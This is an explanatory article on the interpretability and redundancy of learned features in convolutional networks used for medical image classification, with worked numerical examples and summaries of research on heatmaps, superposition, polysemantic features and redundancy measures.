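# Why deep convolutional features are hard to interpret and often redundant, and what that means for explainable medical classifiers

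## What a convolutional classifier computes and what an explanation of it must supply

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that classifies images using small grids of numbers called filters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the program's answers agree with the labels. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) report in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists, that CNNs have reached expert-level results in screening for diabetic retinopathy, classifying skin lesions and detecting cancer in lymph nodes.

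A convolutional classifier reduces an image to a list of numbers called features, usually 512 to 4,096 of them, and computes the diagnosis from these alone. Explaining the classifier therefore requires explaining the features. This is difficult because few features correspond to anything a clinician would name, and many carry the same information.

### From pixels to a score

To the network, an image is a grid of brightness values. A convolution layer slides a filter, typically 3×3, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the nine filter numbers by the nine pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the feature map. Here is a filter for vertical edges, applied to a tiny image that is dark on the left (brightness 10) and bright on the right (80):

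```
 filter         image                feature map
-1  0  1     10 10 10 80 80         0  210  210
-1  0  1     10 10 10 80 80         0  210  210
-1  0  1     10 10 10 80 80         0  210  210
             10 10 10 80 80
             10 10 10 80 80
```

The positive and negative products cancel over the evenly dark area. The sum is 3 × (80 − 10) = 210 where the filter straddles the boundary. If the image were mirrored, with the bright side on the left, the same boundary would give −210.

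The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The mirrored edge therefore disappears from this feature map, and another filter has to detect it.

Pooling then shrinks the maps. Max pooling, the most common form, keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block. The next convolutional layer applies its filters across all the shrunken maps, so each of its outputs depends on a larger patch of the original image and on combinations of edges rather than single edges. After many such layers, the combinations become very complex.

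In many networks the last reduction is global average pooling, which replaces each remaining feature map with its mean. For the map above, the mean is (6 × 210 + 3 × 0) / 9 = 140. This number is a feature (called a "unit" or "channel" in some papers), and the list of features from all the maps is the feature vector. Averaging discards position, so we can tell from the 140 that there was a good deal of vertical edge, but not where it was.

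The decision layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant. Suppose a network had only three features and had to separate malignant from benign masses:

| Feature | Value in this image | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to 2.4. Adding the constant of −1.0 gives a score of 1.4, which the standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), converts to a probability of malignancy of 0.80. Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the score to −1.6 and the probability to 0.17. Each feature contributes its weight times its value, and these contributions plus the constant equal the score exactly. Some networks stack several layers at this point, and then this breakdown is exact only for the last layer. A feature with a large weight still adds almost nothing to an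 image's score if its value in that image is near zero.

Training adjusts the filters and the weights together. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels, and each training step changes the filters and weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss depends only on predictions and labels, so it has no term for whether a feature means anything to a radiologist or duplicates another feature.

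Researchers evaluate these classifiers with a few standard measures. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). Quadratic weighted kappa, which suits ordered grades such as the stages of retinopathy, measures agreement beyond chance and penalises each error by the square of its distance from the true grade. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities, such as two features, follow a straight-line relationship.

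### Features that began with photographs

Most medical datasets are too small to train millions of filter values from scratch. Developers therefore usually start with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They replace its decision layer and then fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on medical images. This procedure is called transfer learning. A variant that takes less computation freezes the pretrained filters and trains only a new classifier on top, but Yamashita and colleagues describe it as uncommon in medical work because ImageNet photographs look so unlike medical scans.

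Researchers disagree about how much of what a network learns from ImageNet photographs survives fine-tuning on medical images. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, trained networks on roughly 200,000 retinal photographs, starting once from random numbers and once from ImageNet filters. For ResNet-50, a standard design with 23.6 million adjustable numbers, the AUC was 0.964 from the random start and 0.967 from the pretrained one. The gap widened only when they cut the data to 5,000 images, where the AUCs were 0.922 and 0.946. Comparing each layer before and after fine-tuning, they found substantial reuse only in the lowest couple of layers, where filters respond to edges and similar simple patterns. But the lowest layers of ResNet-50 also changed little when training began from random numbers, so a filter that barely changed was not necessarily useful. By contrast, Matsoukas,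 Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, concluded from several medical benchmarks that transfer helps in most cases and that feature reuse matters to its success.

Newer results suggest that the amount of data explains much of the disagreement. In *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet*, Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026) trained five CNN designs ten times each on three tasks, and starting from ImageNet weights gave the best results in 12 of the 15 combinations of design and task. On a chest CT set of 944 images, it raised the F1 of ResNet-50 from 0.52 to 0.91. On a brain MRI set with about 4,500 training images, it raised the F1 from 0.92 to 0.99. The smallest of the five designs never did better than chance on chest CT from a random start, which fits poorly with Raghu and colleagues' finding that small networks gain little from pretraining.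 But every network used the same training settings, and a different learning rate might have fixed this.

The advantage of pretraining on medical images is clearest before fine-tuning. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a frozen network's features to test what those features contain. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the features of the best medically pretrained model gave an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.870 for those of a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning helped the weaker models most, so two classifiers can reach similar accuracy from quite different starting features. This is a reason not to treat good accuracy as a sign of clinically sensible features.

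The inherited network also has more capacity than the medical task needs. A network built to separate 1,000 classes concentrates its capacity in the upper layers, while a retinopathy grader has to separate only five. Raghu and colleagues built a small CNN with about a twentieth of ResNet-50's parameters, and it reached an AUC of 0.958 on the retinal task. Spare capacity in the larger network leaves room for redundant features, but their number has to be measured.

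### Formulas and findings

Radiomics, the field that extracts measurements from medical images, still relies heavily on the older method of defining features by hand in advance. *How to develop a meaningful radiomic signature for clinical use* (Papanikolaou, Matos and Koh, 2020) lists the main families of these features: brightness statistics such as mean, range and entropy; descriptions of a lesion's three-dimensional shape; and texture measures that record how grey levels are arranged next to one another. Each feature has a fixed formula, so anyone who applies it to the same pixels gets the same value. Entropy, for example, is the sum of −p log₂ p over all grey levels, where p is the share of pixels at each level. It is 0 for a lesion of one uniform grey and 3 for a lesion spread evenly over eight levels. However, someone usually has to outline the lesion first, and two readers may draw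 different outlines. A formula can also capture only what its inventor thought to measure.

A feature defined by a formula does not necessarily have a clinical meaning. Papanikolaou and colleagues distinguish "semantic" features, which radiologists use to describe lesions, from "agnostic" features, such as entropy, which are mathematically well defined but not part of radiologists' vocabulary.

Mammography has the most orderly vocabulary of this kind. The American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains a lexicon called BI-RADS, and on ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) the reader picks one term each for a mass's shape, margin and density. The shape is oval, lobulated, round or irregular. A circumscribed margin is sharp along at least 75% of its length, and a spiculated margin has lines radiating from the mass. Each heading has four options, so every mass gets one of 64 descriptions.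 The reader then assigns an assessment category tied to a likelihood of cancer, from essentially 0% up to 95% or more, and to a recommended next step.

These terms are conventions, and they change. In its notes on the current edition, ACR (2025) removed "microlobulated" as a margin type because readers confused it with the shape, and told them to report such margins as indistinct. A network feature that perfectly tracked microlobulated margins would therefore no longer have the BI-RADS name it had in 2013.

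A learned feature is fully defined by all the filter values in the layers beneath it, and it has no short formula or definition in words. Finding out whether it tracks spiculation takes an experiment, unless the designers built that finding into the network. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and Tao (2021) designed a mammography network that bases its predictions on the mass margin, and they reported that it classified margins no less accurately than a conventional network trained on the same data.

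### Where, which and what

People use the word "explanation" for at least three different products: a heatmap of the places in the image that raised the score, a list of the features that raised it, and a statement of what those features mean. The first two come out of the same arithmetic. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, observed that when the score is a weighted sum of pooled feature maps, one can postpone the pooling:

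score = Σₖ wₖ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ fₖ(x,y) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x,y)

Here fₖ(x,y) is the value of feature map k at position (x,y), and wₖ is its weight. (They pool by summing instead of averaging, which only rescales the weights, and they ignore the constant.) Adding over positions first gives each feature's contribution. Adding over features first gives one number per position, and enlarging this grid of numbers to the size of the image produces the heatmap, which they called a class activation map. Grad-CAM, a later method that has become the default, extends the idea to other network designs by replacing the weights with gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a feature map changed. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies offered any explanation of their model, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

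The formula also shows that a heatmap omits how much each feature contributes at a given spot. A spot where three features contribute 3.0, −1.0 and 0 looks the same as one where they contribute 0, 0 and 2.0, because both sum to 2.0. Rudin (2018) shows in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for one photograph of a dog, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute". The problem is worse in mammography, because the shape, margin and density of a mass all occupy the same place. A heatmap centred on the mass is compatible with a score driven by spiculation, high density, or some property of the pixels that has no name.

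Heatmaps are also coarse. The maps of Zhou and colleagues had at most 14×14 cells, while many medical signs are tiny. A microaneurysm in the retina, for example, appears as a small red dot. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of human readers on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed; matching the model's answers is not enough. In Rudin's criminal justice example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history, and a second model that uses race might reproduce most of its predictions because race correlates with both. The second model would be a wrong explanation of the first, even where their predictions agree. Rudin also argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly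 faithful one could replace the original. That argument is strong against separate models built to imitate a classifier, but it has less force against the list of contributions, which is the decision layer's own arithmetic. However, a clinician can't interpret "feature 1 added 3.0" until someone establishes what feature 1 responds to.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is agreement with what an expert would expect. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the regions experts chose aligned strongly with Grad-CAM's in 74.7% of cases, and experts reported more trust after seeing the maps in 86.7% of evaluations. The paper acknowledges that this agreement cannot show how the network reached its prediction. A faithful heatmap can also look absurd to a radiologist, for example if it highlights a scanner mark that the model relied on.

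The usual test of a heatmap's faithfulness is deletion, which hides the hottest parts of the image first and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a breast MRI classifier and found that the result depended on how they hid those parts. Their classifier was a transformer rather than a CNN, so it processes an image as patches and can skip some of them entirely. When patches were skipped, the average confidence over the whole deletion was 0.336 in the order set by Grad-CAM and 0.512 in random order, so the heatmap clearly did better than chance. When patches were covered with black squares, the figures were 0.347 and 0.355, probably because black squares are so unlike anything in the training images that they disrupt the model's predictions wherever they are placed. The classifier was only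 moderately accurate, at 57% over three classes, so the ranking of methods may not apply to better models. The problem with black squares probably does, and it is harder to avoid in a CNN, which needs a pixel value in every position.

A list of features can be tested more simply, by setting a feature to zero and recomputing the score, as in the example with three features. This test cannot establish what a feature means. Saying that feature 1 stands for spiculation implies that it is high when a mass is spiculated and low when it is not, across patients and scanners. It also assumes that the feature responds to one kind of pattern, but many features are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns.

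## Why a single learned feature rarely matches one clinical finding

Ordinary training does not favor using one feature for each clinical finding, because many different sets of features yield exactly the same scores. A layer can also store more patterns than it has features, a label describes little of what is in the image, and most medical networks start from filters trained on photographs. The ReLU step only partly counteracts these effects.

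### Different features, identical scores

Let f be the feature vector and W the weights of the decision layer, so that the scores are Wf plus a constant. Let M be any invertible matrix, which is a reversible way of mixing the features. If we replace f with Mf and W with WM⁻¹, the scores stay the same for every image:

(WM⁻¹)(Mf) = W(M⁻¹M)f = Wf

Suppose feature 1 measures only spiculation and feature 2 only density. For one mass their values are 2 and 1, and their weights are 1.5 and 0.4, so together they add 3.4 to the score. Now let M replace the two features with their sum and their difference, which are 3 and 1. The matching weights are 0.95 and 0.55, and 0.95 × 3 + 0.55 × 1 is also 3.4. The second network gives every patient the same score as the first, but each of its features mixes spiculation and density. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, but this doesn't rule out every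 such replacement, because the sum of the squared weights stays the same if M is a rotation.

The argument assumes that the layers below can produce the mixed features Mf, but ReLU restricts which mixtures they can produce. If a mass has spiculation 1 and density 2, spiculation minus density is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Sums can also change. If the inputs are 1 and −1, applying ReLU before adding gives 1, while adding first gives 0. Only reordering the features and multiplying each by a positive number give the same result before or after ReLU for all inputs. ReLU therefore makes individual features different from arbitrary mixtures of them, but it doesn't make them match clinical findings. If spiculation and density are both positive, their sum is too, so a network can learn that sum as one feature.

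Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how far trained networks favour single features. They assembled photographs with labels for nearly 1,200 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects. For each feature, they marked the places where its map reached its top 0.5% of values and compared these with the labelled regions. A feature counted as a detector of a concept if the overlap exceeded a lenient 4% of the two regions' combined area. They then randomly rotated the 256 features in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early CNN. The next layer can reverse the rotation, so accuracy is unchanged, but the rotated features matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. This contradicted an earlier claim that single features are no more meaningful than random mixtures.

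Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a common mean and spread during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. They suspected that it lets the network rotate its features more easily. Batch normalisation can't be decisive, though, because ResNet uses it and had the most detectors of the four designs they compared.

More recent work also suggests that ReLU makes features clearer. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) scored a feature's clarity by how similar the images that activate it most are to one another. ResNets had clearer features than vision transformers, which often don't use ReLU. The two designs differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about ReLU.

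### More patterns than features

Comparing single features with random mixtures is a weak test, because a layer may contain particular mixtures that are easier to interpret than any single feature. This can happen through superposition, in which a network represents each pattern as a direction, meaning that several features rise and fall together in fixed proportions.

Suppose a layer has two features and the network has to report three findings, A, B and C. It can represent the findings as arrows of length 1, spaced 120° apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). If several findings are present, the feature values are the sum of their arrows. The decision layer scores each finding by multiplying each feature value by the matching coordinate of that finding's arrow and adding the two products.

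| Findings present | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one finding is present, the network gets the right answer despite having fewer features than findings. When two are present, both scores drop to 0.5 but still stand out. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the image looks the same as a healthy one. Superposition therefore causes few errors when findings rarely occur together, but more when they often do.

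Feature 1 equals A − 0.5B − 0.5C and feature 2 equals 0.87 × (B − C), where A, B and C are the strengths of the three findings, so neither feature isolates one finding. A value of −0.5 in feature 1 could mean B or C, and setting feature 1 to zero changes the scores for all three findings. But anyone who looked at just the images with the highest values of feature 1 would see only finding A and would wrongly call the feature a detector for A.

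ReLU doesn't prevent this arrangement. Adding 1 to both features makes every value in the table zero or more, so ReLU doesn't change them, and the constants in the decision layer can cancel the shift. Interference also shrinks in larger layers. In a layer with 512 features, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√512, or 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the example. Such a layer can represent many more patterns than it has features.

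Human tests support the idea that readable directions often combine several features. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested 481 participants on images chosen using ResNet-50 and an older design, VGG-16. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated either a single feature or a learned direction, then picked which of two new images shared the pattern. People did better with the directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50's directions were spread over more features than VGG-16's, which indicates more superposition. ResNet-50 was the more readable network, but comparing single features did not reveal this. The experiment used only one of ten learned directions for each feature, so it shows that readable directions exist, but not that most directions are readable.

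If features mix patterns because a layer has too few of them, wider layers should have cleaner features. Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 features and found many more distinct concepts at similar accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 features added little. Dreyer and colleagues measured polysemanticity by splitting a feature's most activating images into two groups and checking how much the groups differed. They found more polysemantic features in the narrow ResNet-18 and more redundant ones in the larger, wider ResNet-101. Widening a layer to separate the patterns may therefore also produce duplicates. Any set of images can be split into two groups, so *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) calibrates its score against what chance would produce.

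A medical network may be short of features if it began as an ImageNet classifier, because its layer may still be crowded with patterns for everyday objects. Otherwise, a shortage isn't obvious, since a medical network usually has only a few classes to separate.

### Coarse labels and inherited filters

A label such as "malignant" applies to the whole image and doesn't identify which signs are present. If spiculation and an irregular shape usually occur together, one feature that responds to both may lower the loss about as well as two separate ones. A network can also ignore a sign entirely if another is enough to predict the label. *PatchNet* (Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about skin lesions. It describes a network that classifies each small patch separately and averages the results, so it must find evidence in many places. On images where experts had marked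 signs of melanoma, the network's heatmaps recovered 68.8% of the marked area on average, compared with 28.5% for Grad-CAM on a conventional network. Grad-CAM's coarse maps probably account for part of the gap. In two benign cases, though, Grad-CAM highlighted bandages as evidence of malignancy. A bandage may be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

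A medical classifier pretrained on photographs inherits some features that have no medical purpose. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred features related to dogs in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning does not necessarily repurpose such features. For a single malignancy score, the training signal that reaches feature k is (p − y)wₖ, where p is the predicted probability, y is the label (0 or 1) and wₖ is the feature's weight. If wₖ is close to zero, the feature receives hardly any correction and can stay in the layer even though it is irrelevant.

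*Deep Learning Assessment for Mining Important Medical Image Features of Various Modalities* (Apostolopoulos, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2022) compared frozen filters learned from photographs with filters trained on medical images from random starting weights. The study tested seven standard networks and its own modified VGG19 on eleven medical datasets, including CT, X-ray, heart scans, skin photographs and microscopy. Some of the deeper networks improved greatly when trained on the medical images. Xception, for example, went from about 34% to about 91% accuracy on one set of cell images. The modified VGG19, the best network on most datasets, barely changed. On one set of lung nodules, it scored 84.9% with the frozen filters and 82.5% when trained from scratch. A classifier can therefore do well on nodules with filters that were never trained on nodule images.

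They also inspected the feature maps of the modified VGG19 and concluded that at least half of the features had no medical importance. They estimated this by eye, using one random image per dataset and nine random maps from each of several layers. In skin photographs, some early maps followed skin texture and hair. One image can't establish what a feature responds to in other patients, and a map that looks meaningless may still carry diagnostic information. The same experiments also provide some evidence for medically useful features. After training on one collection of lung nodules, the network scored 74.4% on a second collection, compared with 69.8% when it trained on the second collection. But the second collection was small, so the gain may have come from having more training images, and in several other pairings accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

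### What people can predict about a feature

Researchers can test whether a feature is readable by asking people to predict what activates it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed crowd workers the nine images that activated a feature most and the nine that activated it least. The workers then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Across 767 features from nine networks, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither network size nor the amount of training data made a difference. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, but none was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the oldest of them.

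The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the features, because the new photographs were the most extreme examples available. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of each feature's values, accuracy fell sharply. This drop would be expected if many features, like feature 1 in the example with three findings, look clean only at their highest values.

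People can also succeed by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. Participants should have been guessing, but they still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer because they could work out from the least activating images what the feature was not about. Relative to these baselines, the transformer scored higher than ResNet-50, although its raw score on the original task was lower.

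Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the two-choice task with a program that judges how similar two images look. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with those of human participants. They used it to score more than 70 million features in 835 networks and found that networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Networks differed mainly in how many features scored close to chance. When the researchers followed one ResNet-50 through training, its scores peaked after the first pass through the data and then declined as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors of colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. Because the program imitates the two-choice task, choosing by elimination may inflate its scores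 too.

Other evidence on training time conflicts with this. Dreyer and colleagues found clearer features in a ResNet-50 trained on a longer schedule than in the standard version. They examined only the last layer before the decision and used a different measure, so both results could be correct. Developers can't assume that a more accurate network has either more or less readable features.

In a 2026 experiment, Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract directions from six vision transformers. Rather than doing the two-choice task, 377 participants either clicked where a direction would be active in a new image or described the direction in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet labels scored 86. Four general-purpose foundation models of about the same size, trained on broad image collections, scored between 71 and 80. Accuracy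 on standard benchmarks did not predict these scores, although six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Directions that were active in a small, well-defined part of the image were easier to understand. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score, so a clinician's confidence about what a feature means is poor evidence that they have understood it.

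These experiments used everyday photographs and members of the public. Radiologists may recognise patterns in a scan that laypeople would miss, but they face a higher standard because the pattern has to match a defined finding. Some patterns may have no name in any vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, counts a pattern as a concept even if no natural human description fits it, and notes that researchers have hardly explored such concepts.

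### Features that do match findings

Some features do correspond to recognisable things. Bau and colleagues rotated 256 AlexNet features, and human raters found 194 of them interpretable in their original, unrotated form. In DeepMiner, a study of mammography networks, experts could name 45 of the 60 features examined.

Changing the training procedure may increase the number. Adversarial training looks for a tiny change δ to each image x that raises the loss L as much as possible, and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed image:

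min over θ of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ(x + δ) is the network's prediction for the changed image, and y is the correct label. Pixel patterns too faint for people to see become unreliable under this procedure, so the network should rely more on visible structures. Khakzar, Albarqouni and Navab (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization*, applied it to a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained the network normally at first, then with half of the images altered. They compared class activation maps with boxes marking the disease on 880 images. Localisation improved for an enlarged heart, pneumonia and infiltration, got worse for nodules, and was similar or slightly better for the other four conditions.

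This is encouraging, but it doesn't test individual features. A class activation map combines all the features, so it can move closer to the disease while every feature remains polysemantic. Results on photographs are also mixed. In 2023 tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, people found an adversarially trained ResNet-50 much easier to understand than the normal one when they saw synthetic images generated to activate a feature, but real photographs remained far more helpful than synthetic images for both networks. A more direct approach penalises the network during training for having many features active at once. Dreyer and colleagues found that this made features clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant, though they tested it on photographs.

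They also examined a melanoma classifier based on VGG-16. Using an image-and-text model trained on skin lesions, they matched written descriptions to each of the 512 features in the classifier's last layer before the decision. Some features matched signs that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-white veil and irregular streaks. Others matched rulers, blue bandages and reddened skin, and the classifier relied heavily on several of these. The bandages counted towards a benign result, the reverse of what Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw.

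Dreyer and colleagues used these names to find and remove 40 features linked to artefacts such as red skin. On images without artefacts, accuracy for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with the better of their corrections. But when they added a red tint to images of other lesions, the pruned network's accuracy still fell by more than 20%. The remaining features evidently still carried information about red skin, though none had that label. Only retraining on images with added artefacts made the network much less sensitive to them.

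## How duplicated information in a feature layer is measured

The pruned melanoma classifier may have kept reacting to red skin because the removed features were redundant, meaning that other features in the layer already supplied their information. Researchers measure redundancy in four main ways, and each has a blind spot. A layer with four features and four images is enough to show how they work:

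| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Feature 2 is a copy of feature 1, and feature 3 is the sum of features 1 and 4. The layer therefore holds only two independent numbers. Any two features are enough to work out the rest, unless they are features 1 and 2.

### Correlation and principal components

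The simplest measurement is the correlation between two features a and b over all images i, where ā and b̄ are their means:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)² ]

Features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1, and features 1 and 4 have a correlation of 0. Feature 3 has a correlation of 0.71 with each of the others. If we delete one feature from every pair with a correlation above 0.9, we lose feature 2 and keep the other three. One of those three is still redundant, but we can't detect this by checking pairs one at a time.

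Correlation can also exaggerate redundancy. If spiculation and an irregular shape usually occur together, a detector for one will correlate strongly with a detector for the other, even though the two will give different outputs for a patient who has only one of the signs.

Principal component analysis (PCA) examines all the features together. It finds weighted mixtures of features that are uncorrelated with one another and ranks them by variance, which is how much they vary across images. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are these variances in descending order and n is the number of features, the layer needs the smallest k for which

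(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ) ≥ 0.95

In the example the variances are 3.62, 1.38, 0 and 0. The first component explains 72% of the total and the first two explain all of it, so PCA gives the correct answer of two. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) used the 95% cutoff to count redundant features in networks from a quarter to four times the usual width. Doubling the width more than doubled the number of redundant features in every design except Inception-v3.

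Effective rank avoids the arbitrary 95% cutoff. It divides the square root of each variance by the sum of the square roots to get shares p, then raises e to the entropy −Σ p ln p. The result is a count of components, which is 1.94 in the example. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) used effective rank, among other measures, to investigate why 32 learned mixtures of features performed about as well as full feature vectors on breast cancer tissue.

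A principal component with high variance may have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Suppose one feature tracks brightness with a variance of 100 and another tracks the disease with a variance of 1. The first component then explains 99% of the variance, but keeping only that component discards the feature that tracks the disease. Rescaling all features to the same variance prevents this, but it gives a nearly constant feature as much influence as any other.

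This is a practical concern in pathology networks. Mishra and Lotter (2025), in *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested six such networks on small tissue patches from four types of cancer. They measured whether patches from the same group had more similar feature vectors than patches from different groups, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Grouping patches by slide gave scores of 0.60 to 0.76, while grouping patches from different slides by cancer type gave only 0.12 to 0.21. The largest components may therefore describe slides better than diseases. Standardising the stain colours reduced the dependence on slides by only 5.5% to 20.5%. Some of the remaining dependence may reflect real biology, since patches on one slide come from one patient.

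### Comparing part of a layer with the whole

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two sets of features make the same images look alike. We first subtract each feature's mean. The similarity of images i and j, written Kᵢⱼ, is then the sum over the first set of features of the value in image i times the value in image j. Lᵢⱼ is the same sum for the second set, and

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

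Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if the two sets of similarities are proportional. Researchers measure redundancy by comparing a subset of a layer with the full layer. In the example, features 1 and 4 together contain everything in the layer, and their CKA with it is 0.91. But feature 3 alone has a CKA of 0.90, even though it can't distinguish images B and C, which have the same value for that feature. A high CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that a subset has kept the information needed for a diagnosis.

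The most direct way to measure duplicated information is to train a linear probe on a random subset of features and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on all of them. Suppose images C and D show disease. A probe on feature 4 classifies all four images correctly, one on feature 3 gets at most three right, and one on feature 1 or 2 gets two, so the average accuracy for single features is 69%. Five of the six possible pairs allow perfect accuracy, while features 1 and 2 together remain at 50%. The average for pairs is therefore 92%, which doesn't show that one pair stayed at 50%. The result also depends on the task, because all six pairs would allow perfect accuracy if B and D were the diseased images.

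A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract. *Neural network fast-classifies biological images using features selected after their random-forests-importance* (Balluet, Sizaire and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with handcrafted features of dividing cells. Excluding the features that took longest to compute, which included the most informative ones, lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 52.2%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 83.6% without those features and 81.8% with them. The random forest also used more of the remaining features than the linear classifier did, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the remaining features evidently contained much of the excluded information in a form that the linear classifier couldn't use.

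### Diffused redundancy

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, used random subsets to study 30 pretrained networks. They call redundancy "diffused" if almost any random subset above a certain size performs about as well as the full layer. To measure it, they chose a target δ, such as 90% of the full layer's accuracy, and found the smallest number of features, f, for which random subsets reach the target on average. In a layer with n features,

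diffused redundancy = 1 − f/n

This is the share of the layer that one can discard at random. A large layer has too many subsets to test them all, so the researchers tested five random subsets at each of a few sizes. The table gives the results for δ = 90% on four collections of photographs: CIFAR10 (10 classes of everyday objects and animals), CIFAR100 (100 classes), Flowers (102 species) and Pets (37 breeds).

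| Network | Features | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (transformer) | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT S-32 (transformer) | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

ResNet50 could lose 90% of its features on CIFAR10 but only 20% on Flowers. The tasks with about 100 classes generally needed more features than the other two. For CIFAR10, all six networks needed between about 100 and 205 features, even though the widest layer had more than ten times as many as the narrowest. This suggests that the task largely determines how many features are necessary, and that wider layers have more unnecessary ones. Flowers fits this pattern less well, since the number needed ranged from about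 190 to 1,640.

A target of 90% of full accuracy is also lenient, because a classifier with 90% accuracy would meet it after falling to 81%, which would be unacceptable for most diagnoses. ResNet50 stayed within 5% of its full accuracy on CIFAR10 with a random 20% of its features.

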